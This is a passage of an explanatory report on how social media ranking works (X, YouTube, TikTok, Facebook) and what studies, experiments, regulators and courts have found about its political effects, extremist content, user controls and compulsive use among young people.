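But the evidence for this loop is weak. It rests on 961 labelled actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. The extension recorded those actions in the 24 hours after it collected the feeds, so they could not have shaped the feeds in the study, although people's habits may have been similar before. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the loop by experiment. An article in Fast Company Middle East calls the weight on replies a "smoking gun", which is too strong for this evidence.

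The feed may also fit Republicans' values better for a reason that doesn't depend on angry replies from Democrats. X promoted posts that expressed conformity to rules, security and tradition, and demoted those that expressed caring and dependability. This general tilt would fit Republicans' values better regardless of what any individual user did. It could come from engagement across the whole platform, since the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies overall also fitted Republicans' values better. Both explanations could be true, and these data can't show how much each contributes.

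### Switching ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested whether ranking changes what people think. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. In all, 4,965 people finished.

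The 2020 studies of Facebook and Instagram only switched ranking off. In this experiment, the researchers could also measure the effect of switching it on, because about 24% of the participants already used the chronological feed. The table gives results for all four groups.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
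| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching ranking on moved people's views in a conservative direction on all three political questions. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political attitudes, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching ranking off produced no comparable change in the other direction. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation.

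People can change their view of a particular investigation or war without changing their party. The researchers suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change in a few weeks. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The posts in the two feeds plausibly explain the direction. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while posts by news outlets fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Entertainment also rose, to just over half of the ranked feed, so the typical user saw some extra politics in a feed that was mostly entertainment.

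### The small group behind the effect

Although the study had nearly 5,000 participants, the estimated effect of turning ranking on comes from only 1,206 of them, of whom 626 stayed on the chronological feed and 580 switched to the ranked one. The rise of about 5.5 points in the share who rejected the Trump investigations is about 32 people among the 580. Random assignment makes chance unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the true effect could be a third of the estimate.

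These 1,206 people were also unusual because they had chosen a feed that was not the default. On average, they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in serious news than the rest. The results held after the researchers reweighted the two groups to make them similar in such respects. The researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control, and they acknowledge that these might explain part of the difference between switching on and switching off.

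This half of the experiment included more than 3,700 people, so a small sample does not explain that difference. If switching off had an equal and opposite effect to switching on, it should have lowered the combined index by about 0.12, a fall large enough to detect with this many people. The estimate was instead a rise of 0.02, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.06.

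Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from conservative activists, some users then follow those activists, and the activists' posts keep appearing after those users return to the chronological feed.

The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. Those they moved to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, a difference of about ten people in a group of 270. Comparing only chronological feeds was more informative, because changes in follows affect the content of those feeds but ranking does not. In those feeds, conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to the ranked feed, with a range of about 3 to 15 points.

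This supports the claim that following an account has lasting effects on a feed. It is weaker evidence that the new follows changed anyone's opinions, since people whose views were already shifting might follow different accounts. Most users of the chronological feed had probably seen the ranked one before, because it was the default, so the experiment doesn't show how a ranked feed affects someone who has never used one.

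### Moving hostile posts down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change in an experiment published in *Science*. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the experiment used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's ranked feed. An article republished by MEXC reports that showing users fewer of these posts shifted their feelings towards political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared this to about three years of change in the general population.

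A two-point change is too small to notice in a single person. Still, switching between feeds had no detectable effect on such feelings, perhaps because it changed news, entertainment and everything else along with hostile posts. The re-ranking experiment is better evidence about the effect of hostile posts because it left the rest of the feed largely unchanged.

A company may be able to demote posts that provoke people without losing engagement. In work by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how much users liked and shared. Milli and colleagues, who cite this work, call the evidence far from conclusive, and it does not cover the effect on advertising revenue.

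### Ranking by stated preference

If replies can mislead, a platform could instead ask users what they want and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed using posts their participants had already rated. A post scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The simulated feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random.

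The posts in this feed were happier and less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the ranked feed. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The researchers found no significant difference between that feed and the ranked one in how posts made people feel about either political side. A user who gets that feed might still find it more pleasant and conclude that politics has calmed down.

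The researchers changed the rule to break ties in stated score by putting the less hostile post first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. The revised rule no longer relies only on users' stated preferences, because the researchers decided that hostility was bad, but many users would probably accept this tie-breaker.

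The simulation chose from only about twenty posts per person, and ranking by engagement had picked half of them. A platform could do better by searching thousands of posts for civil ones by political opponents, which people might welcome. But it could also do worse, because the simulation used each person's actual answers, and a platform would have to predict most of them from a few surveys.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) are more optimistic about political variety. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. In an initial survey, participants had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage with such posts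 more.

In the interviews, each participant arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The researchers then showed them the same posts ordered by total engagement. The participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top and were about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked feed. One participant thought the engagement-ranked feed was trying to create controversy.

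This doesn't prove that people would choose balanced news for themselves. The participants were designing feeds for someone else, in front of a researcher, from a set of posts that Kim and colleagues had deliberately made politically mixed. The researchers had also excluded four people whose choices showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with. The reasons participants gave are useful, but 20 people are too few to show what young adults in general would choose.

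Ranking by stated preference may also affect racial and religious bias differently from political bias. Milli and colleagues describe earlier research on Facebook in which it reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own racial or religious group automatically but their political group deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect would remove only the automatic bias.

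A feed based on what people would ideally want can also be less tempting. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations of this kind with recommendations based on what people actually want at the moment. People were less likely to choose the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but afterwards they felt their time had been better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This suggests that a platform could get fewer clicks in the short term and still keep its customers.

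In practice, the choice is how much weight to give each kind of evidence. A simple combined score would be:

score = E + λS

E is the engagement score, S is the predicted answer to a survey question, from −1 to 1, and λ sets how much the answer counts. In the earlier example, the post the user agrees with has an engagement score of 0.154, and the infuriating one has 0.280. If her predicted answers are 0.6 for the first and −0.5 for the second, the first ranks higher when λ is above about 0.11, so even a modest weight on her answers can outweigh her replies.

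Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can help keep users. But companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict, and engagement still dominates ranking.

Another approach is to let users set the values they want promoted. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when participants did this for their own X feeds, the resulting order had no correlation with X's own. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", though he guessed that many people care about seeing a variety of views. The simulation by Milli and colleagues gives some reason for his worry, but nobody has yet run such a feed on a large scale for long enough to show whether this happens.

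### What X has changed since the studies

The studies of X's own ranking used data from February 2023, summer 2023 and autumn 2024. X has since rebuilt its ranking. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the code that X published on 20 January 2026 replaced hand-written rules with a model that has the same architecture as xAI's language model Grok. X still ranks posts by predicted engagement, so an angry reply can raise a post's score.

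PPC Land reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a new release of the code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. According to X, an update on 15 May added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run from start to finish. Glitchwire reported that one published version left out the exact weights and some thresholds, so readers could see that replies counted but not how much they counted relative to likes. The public code has since listed weights that make a reply worth ten likes.

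In July, X changed its feed to show people's posts more often to mutual follows, meaning people who follow each other. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, then the company's head of product, who announced the change. He said the ranking had lacked data on mutual follows, which had made the replies under a post feel like a battleground full of strangers.

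Bier had left that job by 18 August, when he responded to the study by Epstein and colleagues. He publicly confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds and that X had known this. According to 404 Media, he said that X had boosted predicted replies 15-fold when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by roughly 90%.

The change could help, because if a reply to a friend counts for 15 times as much as before, posts by friends can overtake posts by infuriating strangers without any change in the strangers' scores. Facebook's multiplier for close connections worked on the same principle, but friends also argue, which is a weakness of both approaches. Bier gave no data for the reduction and did not explain how X identifies ragebait. His statement is good evidence that the company recognised the problem, but outsiders would have to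 repeat the earlier studies to find out whether the change solved it.

### What an opt-out could achieve

In 2026, Australia proposed letting people opt out of ranked feeds. In the *Nature* experiment on X, people who switched ranking off saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, but their political views didn't change. This suggests that opting out would change what people see but probably wouldn't reverse the political effects of ranking, at least within a couple of months.

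Part of the reason is that a chronological feed still includes every account the user found through ranking and followed. An opt-out would work better if people could also review those accounts and unfollow the ones they no longer want. It might have more effect on new users, who could choose before they had found any accounts through ranking. That is a reasonable inference from the lasting follows, but no experiment has tested it.

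The default matters too. X offered a chronological feed in 2023, but only about a quarter of the experiment's participants were using it when they enrolled. Some of the others no doubt preferred the ranked feed, and some had probably never looked for the setting. If most people never opt out, a right to do so would have little effect on the publishers and politicians who write for the ranked feed.

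There is still a good case for letting people choose a feed without predictions, because they may reasonably want one whether or not it changes their politics. But a single switch is a crude remedy for the problem Milli and colleagues found. Their participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but objected to its political posts, so a setting that turned off engagement ranking only for politics would have served many of them better. A chronological feed can also show people more untrustworthy material, as it did in Meta's 2020 experiments.

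## YouTube and TikTok: watch time, extreme content and user controls

YouTube and TikTok rely heavily on how long people watch, while X relies mostly on actions such as likes and replies. Watching takes no effort, so it produces far more data than clicking buttons does, but people can watch a video to the end without wanting to see another like it.

### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube favoured videos that attracted many clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and preview pictures. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow, gives the example of someone who clicks on what looks like footage of the winning shot at Wimbledon and finds a person talking about the match in their bedroom. YouTube then switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. According to Goodrow, views immediately fell by 20%, but the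 company accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value.

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) describe the method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The model trains on records of the videos YouTube showed people and whether they clicked. A showing without a click counts once, while a showing with a click counts in proportion to the time the person then watched. The model learns to estimate these odds:

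odds = Σ Tᵢ / (N − k)

N is the number of showings, k is the number of clicks, and Tᵢ is the time watched after click i. Suppose YouTube shows a video 100 times, and five people click and watch for four minutes each. The odds are ΣTᵢ/(N − k) = 20/95, or about 0.21, which is close to the true average watch time of 0.20 minutes per showing. The approximation works because most showings don't lead to a click.

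Ranking videos by watch time does give misleading ones less of an advantage than ranking by clicks. If ten in 100 people click on a deceptive video and leave after half a minute, it averages 0.05 minutes of watch time per showing. If four in 100 click on an honest video and stay for five minutes, it averages 0.20 minutes, so it ranks above the deceptive one despite getting fewer clicks.

The new measure has its own bias, towards longer videos. Suppose four people in 100 click on a four-minute guide to fixing a tap and watch all of it, which gives 0.16 minutes per showing. If a long introduction means they have to watch for six minutes to get the answer, the figure rises to 0.24, although two of those minutes are wasted. Many YouTube videos did get longer, but ranking may not be the only reason. For years, YouTube allowed mid-video advertisements only in videos at least ten minutes long.

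One remedy is to compare each video with others of similar length, as Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) did in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, using data from the Chinese video service Kuaishou. Watching 50 seconds of a one-minute video can then count for more than watching one minute of a ten-minute video.

Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, which adds watch time that viewers didn't choose, including time when they have fallen asleep or left the room. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) tested autoplay with 76 Netflix users, and those who switched it off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. Netflix mostly shows long programmes, so the effect on a feed of short videos could be larger or smaller.

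On TikTok, each video starts as soon as the user swipes to it. *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (The New York Times, 2021) describes an internal document with a scoring formula much like X's that includes expected playing time. Time spent watching a video adds to that term whether the user is horrified or enjoying it. YouTube tries to correct for this by surveying viewers, who rate videos out of five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time", and trains a model to predict the ratings of people it did not survey.

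### Early evidence on extreme videos

If shocking videos hold people's attention, a system that maximises watch time might lead viewers to more and more extreme ones. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this argument in the New York Times article *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), and many people accepted it.

The first evidence came from programs that followed YouTube's suggestions automatically. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, wrote one that searched for the names of the 2016 US presidential candidates and recorded which videos YouTube recommended next. The Guardian's *"Fiction is outperforming reality"* (2018) reports that 643 of the most recommended videos took a side, and 551 of those favoured Donald Trump. YouTube disputed the method. The program had no viewing history, so it could not show what YouTube recommended to real people. Supporting a major candidate is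 also not in itself extreme.

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) examined extremism more directly in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the channels into groups, from relatively mild critics of progressive politics to the openly white-nationalist "alt-right". Many people who had commented only on the milder channels later commented on alt-right ones.

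That migration could have had many causes, such as links from other websites or the politics of the time, and most viewers never comment. The researchers also collected more than two million recommendations without logging in. Alt-right videos were reachable from the other channels only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. This fits poorly with the idea that viewers drift into extremism one video at a time.

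### What people actually watched

Browsing records can show whether real viewers drift in this way. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, analyzed the desktop browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The far-right audience was small, and its members also tended to visit far-right websites outside YouTube. The researchers found no trend toward more far-right videos as a session went on, though one would be expected if recommendations were leading viewers to them. The records listed the pages people visited but not the recommendations they saw, so the researchers had to infer how people had reached each video.

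Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record the YouTube views and recommendations of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, they report that only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel. Just 0.6%, or about seven people in a sample of this size, accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels.

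These viewers often already subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites, and they had scored high on racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for extremist channels. The study cannot show how the heaviest viewers formed their opinions. They may have done so years earlier, and YouTube may have contributed.

### Automated viewers and altered recommendations

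Automated viewers let researchers change one thing at a time. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) had 100,000 of them each watch videos with a particular political leaning and then follow the recommendations. The share of recommendations from conspiracy channels and other problematic channels grew along the way, especially for viewers on the far right. It never passed 2.5%, but 36.1% of the automated viewers received at least one such recommendation.

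Both sides of the argument can cite this study, because the share of problematic suggestions is small but many people could still see one. If each suggestion independently has a 2.5% chance of being problematic, about 40% of people who see 20 suggestions will see at least one problematic suggestion. The study shows what YouTube offers to someone who keeps accepting its suggestions, but real people reject most of them.

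In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave matched automated viewers the same real person's viewing history. One then watched the videos that person went on to watch, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, those following recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When an automated viewer switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, although the home page took longer.

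Comparing a person's choices with YouTube's suggestions doesn't show what that person would have watched on a site without recommendations, because earlier recommendations had probably influenced the viewing history that all the automated viewers shared.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) measured whether recommendations changed people's minds, which none of the studies above did. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and made the recommendations either balanced or politically slanted. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, even heavy slanting had only limited effects on opinions about these policies. But each person used the site only briefly, and the videos were ordinary political argument, so the experiments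 provide little evidence about someone who watches extremist channels every night for a year.

### Radicalisation, demand and the changes of 2019

Most people in these studies watched no extremist videos, and those who did were usually looking for them. This evidence falls well short of showing that the algorithm radicalises ordinary viewers.

YouTube can shape demand as well as follow it. A subscriber to an extremist channel may have chosen it freely, but YouTube's suggestions of more such videos can still deepen the habit. Ranking also affects what people make, as Facebook found when its ranking gave posts points for comments and publishers adapted. A rare effect can matter on a service with more than two billion users, since 0.1% of them would be more than two million people. A sample of 1,181 would be expected to contain about one affected person.

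Another difficulty is that YouTube changed its recommendations during the dispute. In January 2019, it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. By December, it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70%. If that is right, this watch time had been more than three times as high before the change.

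The company did not give outsiders the data to check this, but Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected about eight million recommendations over 15 months for *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. By the end, conspiracy videos were about 40% less common in the sample than before the announcement. Both figures suggest that the critics in 2018 had found a real problem.

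The extension study and both tests with automated viewers came after these changes, so they cannot show that YouTube was equally harmless in 2016. The large study of browsing records covers the earlier period and found little sign of a general drift even then, so it is the best evidence against the original claim, although it did not record the recommendations.

### Buttons for unwanted videos

YouTube gives users several ways to say they don't want a recommendation. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested four of them in *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022). For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers either to a group whose button triggered one of YouTube's own controls or to a control group whose button sent YouTube nothing.

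The extension recorded more than 567 million recommendations. Research assistants judged whether pairs of videos were similar, and Mozilla used their judgments to train a program to compare later recommendations with the videos people had rejected. The table shows how much each control reduced similar recommendations, compared with sending no feedback.

| YouTube's control | Similar recommendations prevented |
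|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

After pressing "not interested" on a video, a user would still see about 89 of every 100 similar videos they would otherwise have seen. The button for blocking a channel worked best, but it cannot stop similar videos from other channels.

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not considered how its systems work. The first point is reasonable for some of the buttons, since a person who dislikes one bad recipe may still want cooking videos. The same point is a weaker defence of "not interested", which many users would expect to remove more than a ninth of similar videos. The volunteers were probably more critical of YouTube than most people, but random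 assignment makes the comparison between buttons sound. The results date from 2021 and 2022, and YouTube may have changed the controls since.

### Letting users describe the feed they want

Language models now make it possible to sort posts and videos by a user's written description of a whole kind of content, rather than by button presses that each apply to one video. This is another way to rank by stated preference.

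Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. A user might ask to see more science facts and avoid video games. When the extension cannot determine whether a video fits, it asks the user during viewing and refines the description. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding gaming videos. The extension inserts and removes videos directly, and it also simulates the user's behaviour, because YouTube's ranking responds to behaviour and can pick up the preference that way.

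A ten-day study of only 15 people compared Compass with a version in which users had to remember to update their preferences and start the adjustment themselves.

| Average per group | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed the user wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on wanted videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |

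One change among seven people would give an average of 0.14, so almost nobody in the second group revised anything. The researchers found that these people tended to forget the system existed, which helps explain why settings pages have so little effect even when they work. The two groups rated their versions about equally easy to use, so the extra questions did not seem to bother people.

With so few participants, one or two unusual people could shift the averages a lot. Some of the improvement is also unsurprising, since Compass put matching videos directly into the feed. Even with this help, about half of what people saw was not what they wanted.

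People may also describe their wishes badly. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour, for example, may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with 400 people who designed feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose or build their own ranking. Everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, which topics belonged in it, and what kinds of post would be useful or unwelcome. The others got similar advice in writing and revised their descriptions alone.

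Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% were neutral. Preferences split almost evenly among those who revised their description on their own, so the gain came from the interview questions and not just from a second attempt.

This is better evidence than the Compass study because of its size and comparison group, although more than half of the people interviewed did not prefer the result. Popowski and colleagues compared one custom feed with another, so they did not show that people would give up an engagement-ranked feed for either. They also did not test video, where someone who designed a sensible feed in the morning may feel like watching something else at midnight.

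### Compulsive use by young people

Compulsive use is use that people struggle to control even when it harms their sleep, schoolwork or relationships. Long hours are a warning sign but not proof, since a teenager may spend an evening watching videos about guitar practice and be glad they did.

The World Health Organization's European office reported in 2024 on a survey of nearly 280,000 children aged 11, 13 and 15. It counted social media use as problematic if a child reported at least six of nine signs, such as failing to cut down or lying about time spent. The share of children with problematic use rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* cites figures from the European Commission, the EU's executive, showing that TikTok was the most used platform after midnight among those aged 13 to 18, and that 7% of children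 aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. These figures measure how much people use the services and how they feel about it, not what causes either.

Xiao and colleagues (2025, *JAMA*) followed 4,285 American children for four years from about the age of ten. Children whose social media use became more addictive were about twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour. This suggests that loss of control matters more than hours of use, but the study could not establish cause. Unhappy children may turn to their phones for relief, and trouble at home could lead to both addictive use and suicidal behaviour.

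Experiments are better at separating cause from correlation. Thai and colleagues (2023) asked some of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Afterwards, that group felt better about their weight and appearance than those who carried on as usual. However, participants knew which group they were in, and the experiment limited all social media use, so it doesn't show whether ranking, autoplay or other people's photographs caused the harm.

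In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults, paying some to use their phones less and letting others set binding limits. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on a group of apps including Instagram and YouTube. This supports the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people keep scrolling past the point where they would choose to stop. The estimate may not hold for teenagers, who could easily have less self-control than adults, or for TikTok, which was not in the group.

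There is fairly good evidence that many people use these services more than they want to, and some evidence that cutting down helps distressed young people. The evidence that a particular feature of TikTok or YouTube causes illness in children is much weaker.

### The European case against TikTok

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. The Act does not require proof that a feed made a particular child ill.

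The European Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it said TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called these findings false and meritless.

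On 6 November 2026, the Commission went on to challenge how TikTok's feed chooses videos. According to Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026), the Commission says that when someone watches or likes videos about weight loss or sadness, TikTok recommends more. Choosing "not interested" may not stop them, it says, because the system puts viewing time ahead of what users say they want. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to explicit preferences.

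Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as people showing what they eat in a day, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. Officials said that "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. They kept the test methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them, which means outsiders cannot yet judge the results as they can judge Mozilla's.

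TikTok may have better evidence. Martin also describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The feed's effects cannot be determined from one death, but comparing the control group with other users might show what the changes achieved.

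TikTok has rejected the November findings as ["fundamentally inaccurate"], according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All the findings on TikTok's design are still preliminary, and the Commission has not fined the company for it. According to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026), TikTok can now examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

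### Trials and settlements in the United States

American courts have had to consider causation more directly. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jurors were not unanimous. TikTok and Snapchat's maker, Snap, had settled with her before the trial.

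Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that the plaintiff's lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her depression and other problems. They did not have to show that social media was the only cause, or even the main one. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos, since US law protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. The case therefore focused on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

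Meta pointed to her troubled home life. YouTube said she had watched Shorts for an average of only one minute a day since it launched in 2020. That is a good argument against blaming the endless Shorts feed, but she had already been using YouTube for years before the launch. A verdict about one person also cannot show how often such harm occurs.

Meta and YouTube said they would appeal, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. The companies have since settled most of the cases that were about to go to trial. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection on 2 November, when Snap, the last defendant, settled with two teenagers, according to Jones's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). A settlement is poor evidence of whether the claims were true, because settling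 limits a company's costs and, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out, keeps its executives off the witness stand and its documents out of public view.

Some settlements do change the products. In September, TikTok agreed to new protections for teenagers in Alabama and to pay the state $116.2 million. Keller (2026) notes in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Alabama will get another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too, which gives its officials a financial interest in those states settling. A European official told reporters that the Alabama deal does not go as deep into the recommendation system as the Commission's case.

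YouTube has agreed in principle to pay thousands of school districts about $3 billion and add safeguards for teenagers, according to BolNews' *YouTube's $3B Settlement in US School District Lawsuits*, which cites Bloomberg. Most of the districts and a federal judge still have to approve the deal. TikTok, Meta and Snap remain defendants in a federal trial over schools in Tucson, Arizona, due in February 2027, and the next test cases in Los Angeles are due in March.

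## How people judge feeds and computer opponents

Social media users and people playing against a computer can judge the system only by what appears on the screen, while courts and regulators can demand a company's documents about its feed. Users and players guess wrong for at least four reasons. They attribute intentions to software, or to other people when software is responsible. They don't know what would have happened otherwise. They see only selected output, such as the posts ranked at the top. And they expect a program that succeeds at one task to succeed at others, as a person with the same skill probably would.

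### Blaming friends for missing posts

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, asked 40 Facebook users whether a post would appear in their feeds if a friend shared it with all her friends. Facebook was already leaving out many posts, but 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know this. They thought they received everything their friends posted, and that they missed posts only because they scrolled too quickly or didn't visit often enough.

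The researchers then showed each person two columns, one with everything their friends had posted over a week or less and one with only the posts Facebook had put in the feed. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had been wrong about friends whose posts never appeared. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Some had concluded that a friend was choosing not to share things with them because they weren't close.

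Those conclusions were sensible if one believed that the feed showed every post, because a friend's silence would then be the friend's own doing. That belief was wrong, but a post that never appears gives nobody a reason to question it.

Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session. When the researchers let them rearrange friends and posts, they changed how often 43% of their friends should appear but moved only 17% of the posts between "shown" and "hidden". Thirty people answered a follow-up two to six months later, and 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Learning about the filter had corrected their beliefs about their friends but barely changed their opinion of Facebook.

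The study ran from April to November 2013 with participants from one part of Illinois, according to Social Science Space. The 62.5% figure therefore describes a small group more than a decade ago and can't be used to estimate how many people are unaware today.

### Attitudes to ranking in 2026

Teenagers now talk about feed ranking as a familiar part of life. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash*, the education researcher Emily Weinstein reports that they say things like "My algorithm is just not great on that app". She doubts that this familiarity protects them, because a feed can still affect people who understand how it works. One 17-year-old complained to her that every refresh brought more posts about school proms.

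YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of American adults prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. The six-point lead for algorithmic feeds could be chance, since it comes from only part of the sample, but it is very different from their 20-point deficit among Americans as a whole.

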